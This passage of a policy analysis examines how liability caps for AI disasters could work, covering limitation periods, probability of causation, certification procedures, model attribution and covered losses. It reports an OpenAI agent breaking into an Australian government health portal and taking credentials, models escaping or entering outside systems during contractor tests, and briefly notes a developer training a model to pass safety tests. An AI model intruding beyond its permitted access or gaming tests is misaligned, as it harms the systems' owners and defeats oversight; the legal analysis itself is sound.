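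Updates complicate the release date further. The European directive starts a new ten-year period after a substantial modification. American law bars most claims against the makers of small aircraft 18 years after delivery, but starts a new 18-year period for each replacement part. An AI law could start a new period with each update, though the victim might then have to prove which update caused the harm.

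Training is a worse starting date than release because the time limit would run while the model was still in the laboratory. Starting at training would help only if a model did harm before release. Counting from the injury or its discovery gives victims more time but leaves insurers exposed for as long as anyone uses the model.

The date of the harmful act is the closest equivalent to the date of a nuclear incident. A long-stop running from the act, combined with a discovery period, would let the power company sue in 2040 while giving insurers a final date for claims over each attack. When harm builds up over time, the law would need to start the long-stop at the last harmful act. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions for two years may produce thousands of messages, and it may be unclear whether any single one caused the harm.

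### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

A developer may learn of harm long before the victims do. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for data on public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was June 18 in the United States.

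OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company found it while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI notified the government on September 10 by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

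OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records, and the breach was far below any proposed threshold for a liability cap. A 12-week delay would make little difference to a three-year deadline. But if the deadline ran from the harmful act, a developer could defeat a claim by keeping quiet for four years.

A discovery period would not settle every dispute about a breach like this, because under the American rule the period also starts when the victim "reasonably could have known" of the harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If Services Australia sued, OpenAI could argue that better monitoring would have revealed the breach in June.

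Victims may also learn about an event before they know how much harm it did. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In a later statement, quoted by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. If someone used stolen credentials for a second break-in two years later, a court would have to decide whether the agency discovered that harm in 2026 or when it learned of the second break-in.

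A law could pause the deadline for suing from the day a developer learns of the harm until it tells the victim. Many American states suspend deadlines when a defendant fraudulently conceals what it did, but silence may not count as concealment unless the defendant had a duty to speak. A reporting law could create that duty. In Australia, companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. In November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

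### Harm that only a rate reveals

Tran distinguishes relatively simple risks with long-lasting effects, such as nuclear accidents, from complex and diffuse ones, such as environmental degradation. AI harm that shows up only in statistics is closer to environmental degradation, because it may be impossible to identify individual victims.

Suppose 1,000 people in a region normally develop an illness each year, and the number rises to 1,200 after an AI product becomes popular. Researchers rule out other explanations and conclude that the product caused the extra 200 cases. Let RR be the new rate divided by the old one, here 1.2. The formula that a court could use to estimate whether an attacker needed a model also gives the probability of causation, the chance that the product caused any one patient's illness:

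probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7 percent

Plaintiffs in civil cases must usually show a probability above 50 percent that the product caused their harm. Without other evidence, none of the 1,200 patients can meet that test, so the developer pays nothing even though its product harmed 200 people. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, requiring them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

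The same test makes a developer pay too much when RR is higher. The table assumes 1,000 cases without the product and a loss of $100,000 per patient.

| RR | Cases | Cases due to the product | Probability of causation | Damages under the usual test | Proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 200 | 16.7 percent | $0 | $20 million |
| 2.0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 percent | $0 | $100 million |
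| 2.5 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 60 percent | $250 million | $150 million |

Proportional payment multiplies each patient's loss by the probability of causation. When RR is 1.2, each patient receives $16,667, and the total equals the harm the product did, so the developer has the right financial incentive to prevent it. But the 200 patients whom the product harmed recover only a sixth of their losses, while the other 1,000 receive money for an illness they would have had anyway.

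The formula also depends on good statistics. A rise from 10 to 12 cases in a small town could easily be due to chance. The formula also doesn't count people who would have become ill eventually but did so years earlier because of the product. They were harmed, but their illness adds nothing to the long-run number of cases, so the formula can understate the probability of causation.

A harm threshold is also hard to apply when victims are known only through statistics. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but it does not say whether the victims must be identifiable. If a product caused 200 extra serious illnesses, the total would exceed 50 even though nobody could name 51 of the victims. A court would need to decide whether the statistical increase was enough to meet the threshold, and whether illnesses spread over a year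 counted as a single incident.

### How radiation programs pay uncertain victims

Radiation victims have faced this problem for decades. Testimony to the United States Senate in 2002 raised the question of how a nuclear claimant could prove that exposure caused an illness when records were inadequate. Several compensation programs relax the usual standard of proof.

The American program for nuclear weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, pays $150,000 and medical costs for a cancer that was "at least as likely as not" due to radiation at work. This test is easier to meet than the similarly worded test in ordinary lawsuits, because officials calculate a range of plausible probabilities and use the 99th percentile. A worker can qualify even when the best estimate of the probability that radiation caused the cancer is 16.7 percent, if the range is wide enough. For some groups of workers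 whose doses officials cannot reconstruct, the program presumes that radiation caused any of 22 types of cancer.

Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, people who lived downwind of nuclear tests receive $100,000 if they lived in a listed area during a specified period and later developed a listed disease. No one has to calculate the probability that radiation caused the disease. In 2025 Congress extended the Act to people exposed to radioactive waste in several areas, who can receive smaller payments without proving who was at fault. These areas include parts of greater St. Louis, where residents near Coldwater Creek have been suing.

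Britain's Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases, for nuclear workers, comes closest to proportional payment. It pays full compensation if the probability of causation is at least 50 percent and then reduces the payment in steps:

- three-quarters for 40 to 49.9 percent
- half for 30 to 39.9 percent
- a quarter for 20 to 29.9 percent
- nothing below 20 percent

The 1,200 patients would receive nothing under the British scale because their probability of causation is 16.7 percent. Under a presumption like the one for downwind residents, they would receive $120 million for $20 million of harm. A government may accept that cost for people exposed by its own weapons tests, but in a capped AI regime the extra $100 million would reduce the money available for other victims.

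### Fraud and psychological harm

These programs can estimate a person's exposure from radiation badges, work records or an address. AI-related fraud has no comparable measure. If a new model makes voices easier to imitate, criminals use it, and their victims may never have heard of it. Everyone with a telephone is exposed, so there may be no unexposed group to compare with. Recorded fraud might also have risen because of a recession, better reporting or another company's model.

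Researchers could get a better estimate if the developer released the model in different countries at different times and fraud rose after each release. If they found an RR of 1.2, a victim who lost $30,000 would receive $5,000. This calculation is simple because fraud losses are already in dollars. But fraud also leaves recordings, messages and payment records, which may show that a particular criminal used the model. A victim with that evidence should be able to claim the full loss, and a victim whose evidence suggests an ordinary human caller should receive nothing from the fund.

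Psychological harm is easier to connect with exposure because a chatbot's records show how long each person used it. But lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more, so a high rate of depression among heavy users would not prove that chatbots caused it. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, but a trial that lasts weeks might miss effects that take years to appear.

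Depression is also common without AI, so even many extra cases may produce a low RR. Suppose 8 percent of a million people would normally become depressed, and a chatbot raises the figure to 8.8 percent. The chatbot has harmed 8,000 people, but the probability of causation for each of the 88,000 patients is only 9.1 percent. If the average loss is $20,000, each patient receives about $1,800, for a total of $160 million. If assessing a claim costs $1,000, the scheme spends another $88 million on administration.

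Proportional payment therefore looks more practical for large financial losses with a reliable comparison group than for common psychological conditions. For those conditions, the developer could pay the $160 million toward treatment for everyone affected. This would preserve the financial incentive without requiring thousands of separate assessments, but it would not compensate anyone for lost income.

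### Keeping money for late claimants

When a cap limits the fund, payments to earlier claimants may use it up before late claims arrive. Suppose a $10 billion fund faces $12 billion of claims in the first two years. If it pays all its money to these claimants, they recover 83 percent of what they claimed, and anyone who becomes ill later receives nothing.

A court could instead set aside $4 billion, expecting $8 billion of late claims. The early claimants would share the other $6 billion and any part of the reserve that late claimants didn't need. The result depends on the accuracy of the forecast:

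| Late claims | Early claimants recover | Late claimants recover | Everyone's share if the court had known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 67 percent | 100 percent | 71 percent |
| $8 billion | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| $20 billion | 50 percent | 20 percent | 31 percent |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026) shows that national nuclear laws handle harm that appears late in very different ways. Slovakia allocates half the money to claims from the first six months after an incident, 30 percent to claims from then until the end of the second year, and 20 percent to claims from the third through tenth years. The Netherlands provides up to €3.2 billion of public money if other funds run out, and at least a tenth of it must go to injury claims brought after ten years.

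Poland sets aside 10 percent of the operator's insurance for deaths and injuries. After five years, any remainder also becomes available for property and environmental damage. Spain ranks late claimants last, so a person who claims for cancer in the twelfth year comes behind a hotel that claimed in the second year for income it lost because the accident polluted its beach.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal court decides how to divide the capped money among claims. An insurer or another interested party first asks the court to find that claims may exceed the cap. If the court agrees, its approval is needed for total payments to exceed 15 percent of the cap, or about $2.4 billion of today's $16.3 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Secretary of Energy must then propose a plan for the remaining money. Under the U.S. Code, the plan must allocate appropriate amounts to injuries,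 property damage and "possible latent injury claims which may not be discovered until a later time". The court can change the plan and allow partial payments before anyone knows the total.

The Price-Anderson Act does not specify how much money to reserve for latent injury claims or for how long. Mondaq's *Latent Effects Compensation Under the Price-Anderson Act* warns that payments for latent illness could go to people the accident did not harm and miss others it did. It also says it is unclear whether the court's plan should cover the cost of litigating future claims. In 1988 Congress ordered a presidential commission to recommend ways of deciding and paying latent injury claims, but the Act still has no fixed formula.

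The American procedure would protect AI victims less well if the harm emerged slowly, because the 15 percent limit applies only after a court finds that claims may exceed the cap. If an AI incident with a $10 billion cap produced $3 billion of claims in its first two years, the fund might pay them in full. If another $20 billion of claims appeared in the tenth year, those victims would share the remaining $7 billion and recover 35 percent. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the fund to keep a reserve from the first payment onward for harms that are likely to appear late, such as identity theft after a leak of medical records. Early claimants would then wait for part of their money, even if the late claims never came.

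## Who decides that an incident happened and whose model caused it

A compensation fund cannot pay claims until someone decides that a qualifying event happened and which company's model was involved. A law could assign the decision about the event to a court or an official, or tie it to a measurement such as the length of an outage. The choice affects how soon victims receive money and who can object.

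### A court decides after a trial

If an AI law didn't say who decides whether an incident happened and whose model caused it, the courts would decide. A developer facing a lawsuit would argue that the event met the definition, so the cap limited what it owed. Each side could challenge the other's evidence and appeal, but a final ruling might take years.

Courts could also disagree about the same event. Suppose some victims sue a developer in Ohio and others sue it in Texas. If the Ohio court finds that the event did not qualify for the cap, the Texas court may hold the developer to that finding, because the developer had its chance to argue the point. If the Ohio court finds that the event did qualify, the Texas victims can still dispute that, because they took no part in the Ohio case.

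American maritime law can prevent contradictory rulings by letting a shipowner bring all the claims into one federal court, but victims still have to wait. Six days after the container ship *Dali* destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, the ship's owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. The judge scheduled the trial for June 2026, more than two years after the collapse.

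### An official certifies the event

Certification is supposed to be faster. Outside nuclear law, the most detailed American example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. The House Committee on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a report on a bill to renew the program, explains that the September 11 attacks cost insurers about $45 billion. Many then raised their prices for terrorism coverage or stopped offering it. Under TRIA, the federal government shares insurers' losses from a certified attack. The process has five steps:

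1. The Secretary of the Treasury consults the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The Treasury Secretary must make the decision personally and cannot delegate it.
2. The Secretary must find that the act was terrorism, that it was violent or dangerous, and that it did damage in the United States or to certain American aircraft, ships or diplomatic premises. The attackers must have been trying to coerce the public or the government.
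3. Property and casualty insurance losses must exceed $5 million. The Secretary cannot certify an act committed in a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation coverage.
4. The decision is final, and no court can review it, whether the Secretary certifies the act or refuses.
5. Federal money becomes available only if certified acts cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year in the lines of insurance that the program covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest.

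If an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums suffers a $700 million loss, it pays the first $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer pays $300 million in total. TRIA also caps these payments. Once a year's losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more. In lawsuits over the attack, certification also replaces state-law claims with a single federal one.

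No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism. The usual example of an uncertified attack is the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror the next day. Reported property and casualty losses appear to have stayed below the $5 million minimum for certification, partly because health insurance, which paid many of the hospital bills, does not count toward it. Many companies decline terrorism coverage, and their policies then exclude certified acts, so certifying the bombing might have left a nearby shop unable to claim for broken windows.

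#### The 2026 renewal

TRIA expires at the end of 2027. The original January version of the bill in the House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would have raised the minimum loss from $5 million to $25 million. The House committee lowered the proposed minimum to $10 million and delayed the increase until 2029. In its report, the committee also complained of "harmful delays" that keep policyholders from receiving payment, and proposed that the Treasury decide within 90 days of announcing a review.

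The House passed a revised version on June 29 by 373 votes to 15. According to APPA, an association of publicly owned utilities, the Treasury had asked for more flexibility over timing. Under the new text, printed in the Congressional Record, the Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review and decide within 90 days of the notice. If it lacks information, it can extend the review until a year after the damage occurred. A certification is irrevocable.

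Suppose an attack happens on March 1 and the Treasury starts its review on April 1. It must publish a notice by May 1 and decide by July 30, or by the following March if it extends the review. But the bill sets no date by which the Treasury must start, so an official can avoid deciding by never opening a review. The Treasury also does not have to announce a refusal, although it must explain in a later report why it did not certify an act it reviewed.

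The Senate passed its own extension on September 28. The next day, Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills and that the insurance industry hoped for a final law by the end of the year. Rosanes (2026) noted in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the bills differed on key thresholds.

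The House timetable would suit a bombing better than many AI incidents. If a hospital learned in 2033 that an AI agent had stolen its files in 2027, the one-year extension would already have expired, and officials would have only the basic 90 days to work out what the agent did and whose model it ran on.

#### The political cost of deciding

An official who certifies an AI incident in effect announces that a frontier model contributed to a disaster. That could embarrass a government that had tested the model, bought it for its own agencies or resisted calls to regulate it. Certification might also commit public money or lower the share prices of several large companies. If the law let the government suspend dangerous models, certification could lead people to ask why it hadn't suspended this one earlier.

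Refusing is also risky, because victims may conclude that the government is protecting a powerful industry. An official's safest choice is often to say nothing while the investigation continues, if the law permits it. Under the procedure for declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), silence counts as a refusal after 90 days, and the House bill would treat silence in much the same way once a review had begun.

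An AI law could reverse the default and treat an event as certified unless the official rejected it by the deadline and gave reasons. Developers would object that they could owe billions of dollars because an agency was understaffed. A better compromise might be to send undecided cases to a court automatically. The law could also give the decision to a technical board whose members serve fixed terms, although politicians would still appoint the members and set the board's budget.

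Both TRIA and the ENO procedure rule out judicial review. Barring review makes more sense for TRIA, where the main question is whether the government will share insurers' losses. If certifying an AI incident halved a family's damages, the family would have a strong argument for at least a quick appeal on whether the official had applied the right definition.

### A measurement triggers payment

Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, or index, crosses a set level. A policy might pay a hotel $1 million if wind at a nearby weather station reaches 120 miles per hour. Nobody has to inspect the damage, so the money can arrive within days. The weakness of this approach is basis risk, the risk that the payment will not match the loss.

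Suppose an AI fund pays every hospital $100,000 when a major AI service goes down for at least eight hours. During a nine-hour outage, one hospital loses $400,000 and another loses nothing because it has a backup system. Both receive $100,000. A third hospital loses $250,000 in a seven-hour outage and receives nothing.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance, launched in 2017, shows how a trigger based on deaths instead of dollars can go wrong. It paid out for an Ebola outbreak only if at least 20 people died in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people between 2018 and 2020, but too few died in any second country, so the insurance paid nothing. For COVID-19, it could not pay until 12 weeks after the outbreak began, and it released about $196 million in April 2020.

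Another problem with an AI index is that the company with the most at stake may control the measurement. A cloud provider reports its own outages, and a developer counts its own misused accounts. Wind speed, by contrast, usually comes from a weather agency that has no money at stake. An index also cannot identify the model responsible. If hospital computers fail in 12 states, counting them shows how widespread the failure is but not whether a model was involved.

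Letting an index apply a cap would therefore be risky, because a false reading could reduce the damages owed to thousands of people. A false reading would do less harm if the index only triggered small emergency payments, which a court or official could correct later.

### Finding the model responsible

Everyone knows who operates a leaking reactor, but investigators of an AI disaster might need several kinds of evidence, each held by different companies, to identify the developer.

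| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and system logs | The victim or its cloud provider | What the intruder or agent did, and when | They may name an account or address but not a model; an attacker may delete them |
| Agent logs | The deployer, or the criminal | Which model the agent called and what commands it gave | The deployer may never have kept them |
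| Provider records | The developer, or a company that resells access | The user's requests and the model's answers | Short retention periods; none exist for a model that runs on the user's own computer |
| Model identification | Investigators with a sample of output or a copy of the model | Which model probably produced the output | Short, edited or translated text; models that others have modified |
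| Incident reports | The developer and the government | What the developer knew and when | They cover only what the developer noticed, and may be confidential |

Watermarks and fingerprints are two ways to identify a model. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words a model chooses, and it is there only if the developer added it. Investigators take a fingerprint by asking a suspect model a set of unusual questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. They need access to the suspect model, so they cannot use this method if the attacker has wiped the computer. Neither method works well on a ten-line program, because many models might write the same ten lines.

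Incident reports are more useful to a government than to a victim's lawyer. California's SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, so a victim might have to sue before finding out whether the developer had reported anything.

Investigators have the least evidence when the attacker ran the model locally. Without the attacker's computer, they may know only that the attacker probably used one of several downloadable models. A clever attacker could also edit a log to blame another company's model.

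Several models may also contribute to one event. An agent might use one company's model to plan a task, another's to write the code and a third's to check it. If the code destroys a bank's records, the harm might not have happened without all three. In Tran's simpler example of the medical chatbot, the company that built the chatbot is fairly clearly liable, but the law has not settled whether the developer of the underlying model is also liable. Channeling would settle that question only if the statute specified which company in the chain must pay.

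Companies sometimes avoid creating evidence because it could be used against them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how lawyers provided by cyber insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. He argues that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches have reduced this problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he did the research before joining it. Strict liability for AI catastrophes would still leave room to dispute whose model caused the incident, so his claim that it would "eliminate legal ambiguity altogether" goes too far. A developer that could no longer argue that it was careful would have more reason to argue that the model belonged to someone else.

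Existing law is of limited help when records have been deleted. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company that lost them, but only if the company should have been preserving them for a lawsuit and meant to keep the other side from using them. A developer that routinely deletes conversations after 30 days, before anyone has complained, has probably done nothing wrong under this rule.

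### When a contractor runs the test

People can agree on which model was involved and still disagree about who is responsible for it. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run by the contractor Irregular. Irregular had also built the environments from which Anthropic's models escaped. The companies testing the models would not have needed a watermark to identify them, because they had chosen which ones to test.

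The answer depends on how the law defines the responsible party. Under a definition like the one in Illinois SB3444, which covers whoever trained a frontier model, Meta and Google would be responsible for the incidents. A law modeled on the nuclear treaties would make the operator responsible, and that is arguably Irregular if it controlled the computers and their internet connection. Ordinary negligence law could hold both companies liable if each had made a mistake. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access suggests shared responsibility.

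Making only the contractor liable would work poorly in a large disaster. A testing firm is unlikely to have billions of dollars, and a developer could avoid liability by sending its riskiest tests to outsiders. But if only the developer could be liable, the contractor would have less reason to check its own network. The law could let victims claim from the developer and let the developer recover some of the payout from a careless contractor. It might need to limit that recovery to what the contractor's insurance covers, since the threat of ruin could drive independent testers out of business.

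If one fault in a shared contractor's system released models from three developers, a statute that counted the result as one incident would also have to specify whether the developers shared one cap or each had its own.

### Who would want certification

A developer will ask for certification if it caps the developer's liability, and victims will ask for it if it removes the developer's defenses. If certification does both, victims may disagree about whether to seek it.

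| What certification does | Developer | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a cap | Wants it if damages could exceed the cap | Oppose it if the developer could pay more |
| Removes defenses, as an ENO finding does | Opposes it | Want it |
| Applies a cap, removes defenses and releases insurance money | Wants it if it expects to lose large claims in court | Divided |
| Removes liability altogether | Wants it | Oppose it |

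Suppose a developer is rich enough to pay everyone, and certification would give each victim 40 percent of their losses without proof of fault. A woman with emails showing that the developer ignored a warning has a 90 percent chance of recovering everything in court, so she should oppose certification. A shopkeeper with no such evidence has a 20 percent chance, so he should support it. If the procedure let one lawyer speak for all the victims, one of these two interests would go unrepresented.

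If every developer had to contribute after a certified incident, as reactor owners do, those with no connection to the event would have a reason to oppose certification. The developer responsible might favor it because its competitors would share the bill.

In 2018, MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims of the previous year's mass shooting in Las Vegas to obtain this kind of protection. MGM owned the hotel from which the gunman fired, and its security contractor at the concert below had approval under the SAFETY Act of 2002. The Act limits liability for approved security products and services after an act of terrorism, which it defines as an act that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined meets its criteria. The Secretary had made no such determination about the shooting, but MGM argued that the Act applied anyway and asked federal courts to declare that it owed the victims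 nothing. It later agreed to pay up to $800 million, and no court settled whether the Act required a determination. An AI law should state whether a court can apply the cap when the official has made no decision.

### When the evidence is missing

Legislators could require developers and deployers to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would be long enough for many break-ins, but not for a theft that stays hidden for years. Longer storage costs more and creates a large collection of private conversations that hackers, divorce lawyers and the police may want to read. A developer could reduce that danger by encrypting the records and giving an independent body a hash of each one, a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered the file. A logging requirement would not produce logs from a criminal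 running a downloaded model.

A presumption of causation would help when a company that should have evidence does not produce it. The court would assume that the model caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The EU's 2024 product liability directive lets courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Courts can also presume defectiveness, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Tran sees reforms like these as part of a wider shift of the burden of proof from injured people to developers and deployers.

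Developers can fairly object that it is hard to prove their model was not involved. A company that publishes its model's weights has no records of how others use the copies, so a broad presumption could make it liable for crimes involving any similar model. The presumption would be fairer if it applied only after the victim produced some evidence pointing to the company's model, and only to records the company had a duty to keep.

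Shared liability would deal with cases where nobody can identify the model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a drug had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could show that it had not made the pills.

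The pills were chemically identical, but AI models differ in how readily they help a criminal. A fairer formula might multiply each model's share of use by the rate at which it complies with similar dangerous requests in tests:

developer's share = (use × compliance rate) ÷ the sum of that product for all developers

Suppose that an unidentified model helped to cause $10 billion of damage, and only three developers' models could have been involved.

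| Developer | Share of use | Compliance in tests | Owes by market share | Owes by the weighted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 percent | 1 percent | $6 billion | $2.07 billion |
| B | 30 percent | 1 percent | $3 billion | $1.03 billion |
| C | 10 percent | 20 percent | $1 billion | $6.90 billion |

The weighted formula gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, but it depends on figures that nobody can measure well. Criminals may prefer different models than other users do, no one counts how often people run downloaded copies, and a developer could train its model to refuse only the requests in the test.

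A common fund would spare victims this argument. Trout suggests that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, mainly to improve safety and provide coverage that the market does not. A mutual could also pay victims once it was clear that a member's model had contributed, and let the members settle whose model it was. It would not help if the model came from a developer outside the group.

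### Paying before the decision is final

A law could provide emergency help before the final decision. An official would issue a provisional certificate within, say, 30 days if the available evidence made a qualifying AI incident likely. The fund would then pay part of each victim's losses while the investigation continued. Japan did something similar after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. About five weeks later, Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, announced provisional payments of 1 million yen, then about $12,000, to each household of two or more people that had to evacuate.

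If 40,000 victims of an AI incident each received $10,000, the fund would spend $400 million, or 4 percent of a $10 billion cap. It would deduct these payments from the victims' final awards. If investigators later identified the developer, the fund could recover the money from it.

The hard case is an event that turns out to be unrelated to AI. Few families could repay $10,000 they had spent on rent, so the fund or taxpayers would bear the loss. Officials might also issue provisional certificates too readily, since they would face pressure to help and could reverse the decision later. A developer would worry that jurors would treat a provisional certificate as proof against it. The statute could keep the certificate out of trials, as federal law does with the accident reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

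A provisional certificate should not trigger the cap or bar anyone from suing. Otherwise a victim could lose a $1 million claim in exchange for an early payment of $10,000, because of a finding that investigators later abandoned.

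## Which victims each definition covers

Even after an event qualifies, some victims may have no claim on the capped fund. The law may not cover their kind of loss, or it may exclude them because they worked for the company or live abroad. When losses exceed the cap, these exclusions leave more money for each remaining victim.

Victims whom a definition covers can receive far more compensation than those it leaves out. The tsunami that hit Japan in 2011 destroyed many people's homes and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, which forced others to evacuate. By late 2025 the nuclear evacuees had received more than 11 trillion yen in compensation, according to the World Nuclear Association. The tsunami victims who stayed in the region had together received less than half as much.

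### Kinds of loss

In the U.S. Code, the kinds of loss covered for a nuclear incident (lawyers call them "heads of damage") are injury, illness, death, loss of or damage to property, and loss of the use of property. The original Vienna Convention guaranteed compensation only for death, injury and property loss, and left other losses to national law.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident exposed the weakness of such a short list. The International Atomic Energy Agency's commentary *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains that countries were likely to disagree about which financial losses counted as property damage. For example, a farmer has lost property if the authorities seize his contaminated vegetables, but only income if customers stay away out of fear.

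Both treaties now have longer lists. The IAEA's *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1998) took effect in 2003. The 2004 changes to the Paris Convention took effect in January 2022 and appear in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022).

| Kind of loss | American definition | Vienna, as amended | Paris, as amended |
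|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of or damage to property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income lost because of the victim's own injury or property damage | Loss of use of property; state law decides the rest | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of restoring a damaged environment | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Income lost because the environment is damaged | Not listed | Yes | Only if the victim's interest is direct |
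| Cost of precautions | Official evacuations and states' response costs | Yes | Yes |
| Other financial loss | Not listed | If the country's general liability law allows it | Not listed |

National law determines how far the treaties' added categories of damage extend. The United States belongs to a third treaty, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which has a similar list.

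Several of the new heads of damage cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss to someone who suffers no injury or property damage. The IAEA gives the example of fishermen, who lose income if radiation contaminates the fish in the sea, even though they do not own those fish. A hotel beside a contaminated public beach is in the same position. The fishermen's suppliers may lose business too, and a court must decide whether their loss is too remote. Factory workers who lose their jobs because an accident damaged the factory may qualify only under the last row of the table.

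Apart from the cost of precautions, all these losses must result from radiation. If a ship carrying nuclear material sinks without leaking, and public fear ruins the local fishing trade, the fishermen have no claim under the treaty. An AI law would need a similar rule for losses caused by fear. If AI agents poison one town's water, restaurants there may lose customers because the water is unsafe, and restaurants in the next town may lose customers who wrongly believe that the water there is unsafe too.

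A definition that covers more victims needs a larger fund. The original Paris Convention limited an operator's liability to an amount now worth about $21 million, and the amended version generally requires at least €700 million. The World Nuclear Association points out that the old, narrow definitions greatly reduced the number of claimants but left more money for each of them. Negotiators of the Vienna amendments also worried that financial claims would use up money needed for the dead and injured, so the amended treaty gives claims for death and injury priority when money is short.

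An invented attack on hospitals shows the size of the effect. AI agents that a software company deployed, acting without human direction, disable hospitals in the United States, Canada and Brazil. Thirty patients die, and their families' claims average $10 million, or $300 million in total. The attack also causes $1.6 billion of financial losses:

- $200 million to repair computers and restore records
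- $1 billion of income that the hospitals lose while they cannot use their computers
- $400 million of income that suppliers and temporary staff lose

With a $1 billion cap, the list of heads determines who recovers what:

| What the law pays for | Valid claims | Families | Hospitals' repairs | Hospitals' lost income | Suppliers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and repairs | $500 million | 100 percent | 100 percent | Nothing | Nothing |
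| Also loss of use | $1.5 billion | 67 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent | Nothing |
| Also other financial loss | $1.9 billion | 53 percent | 53 percent | 53 percent | 53 percent |
| The same, with deaths paid first | $1.9 billion | 100 percent | 44 percent | 44 percent | 44 percent |

The amended Vienna Convention bars lawsuits under ordinary law for losses that a country could have treated as nuclear damage but chose not to. If an AI law copied this rule, suppliers who recover nothing from the fund would also have no claim against the developer, the software company or anyone else.

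None of the nuclear lists mentions psychological harm, which matters more for chatbots than for reactors. Diagnosed depression may count as "sickness" or "disease" under the American definition, but distress without a diagnosis probably would not. The treaties refer to "personal injury", which courts in different countries could interpret differently.

If an AI agent opened the wrong valves at a chemical plant and poisoned a river, the treaty lists would cover the cost of restoring the river and the income lost by people who fish there. They would not cover the loss of a beautiful view, because nobody can put a monetary value on it.

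Some losses from AI fall outside all the listed categories of harm. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He was not ill and had lost no property, so a fund that used the American list would not compensate him. Defamation law would still protect him if the AI statute left it in place.

### "Damages to rights in property"

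Under Illinois SB3444, the liability shield bill, if fewer than 100 people die or suffer serious injury, an event qualifies only if it causes at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". The bill does not define that phrase, and whether the hospital attack qualifies depends on what it means.

In law, "damage" is harm and "damages" are the money a court awards for it. The bill's phrase mixes the two. If the phrase means physical harm to property or a fall in its value, only the $200 million of repairs counts. If it means the money owed for interfering with an owner's rights, the hospitals can argue that those rights include the use of their computers. Their $1 billion of lost income would then bring the total to $1.2 billion, enough to qualify. The suppliers had no rights in the hospitals' computers, so their $400 million would probably not count under either reading.

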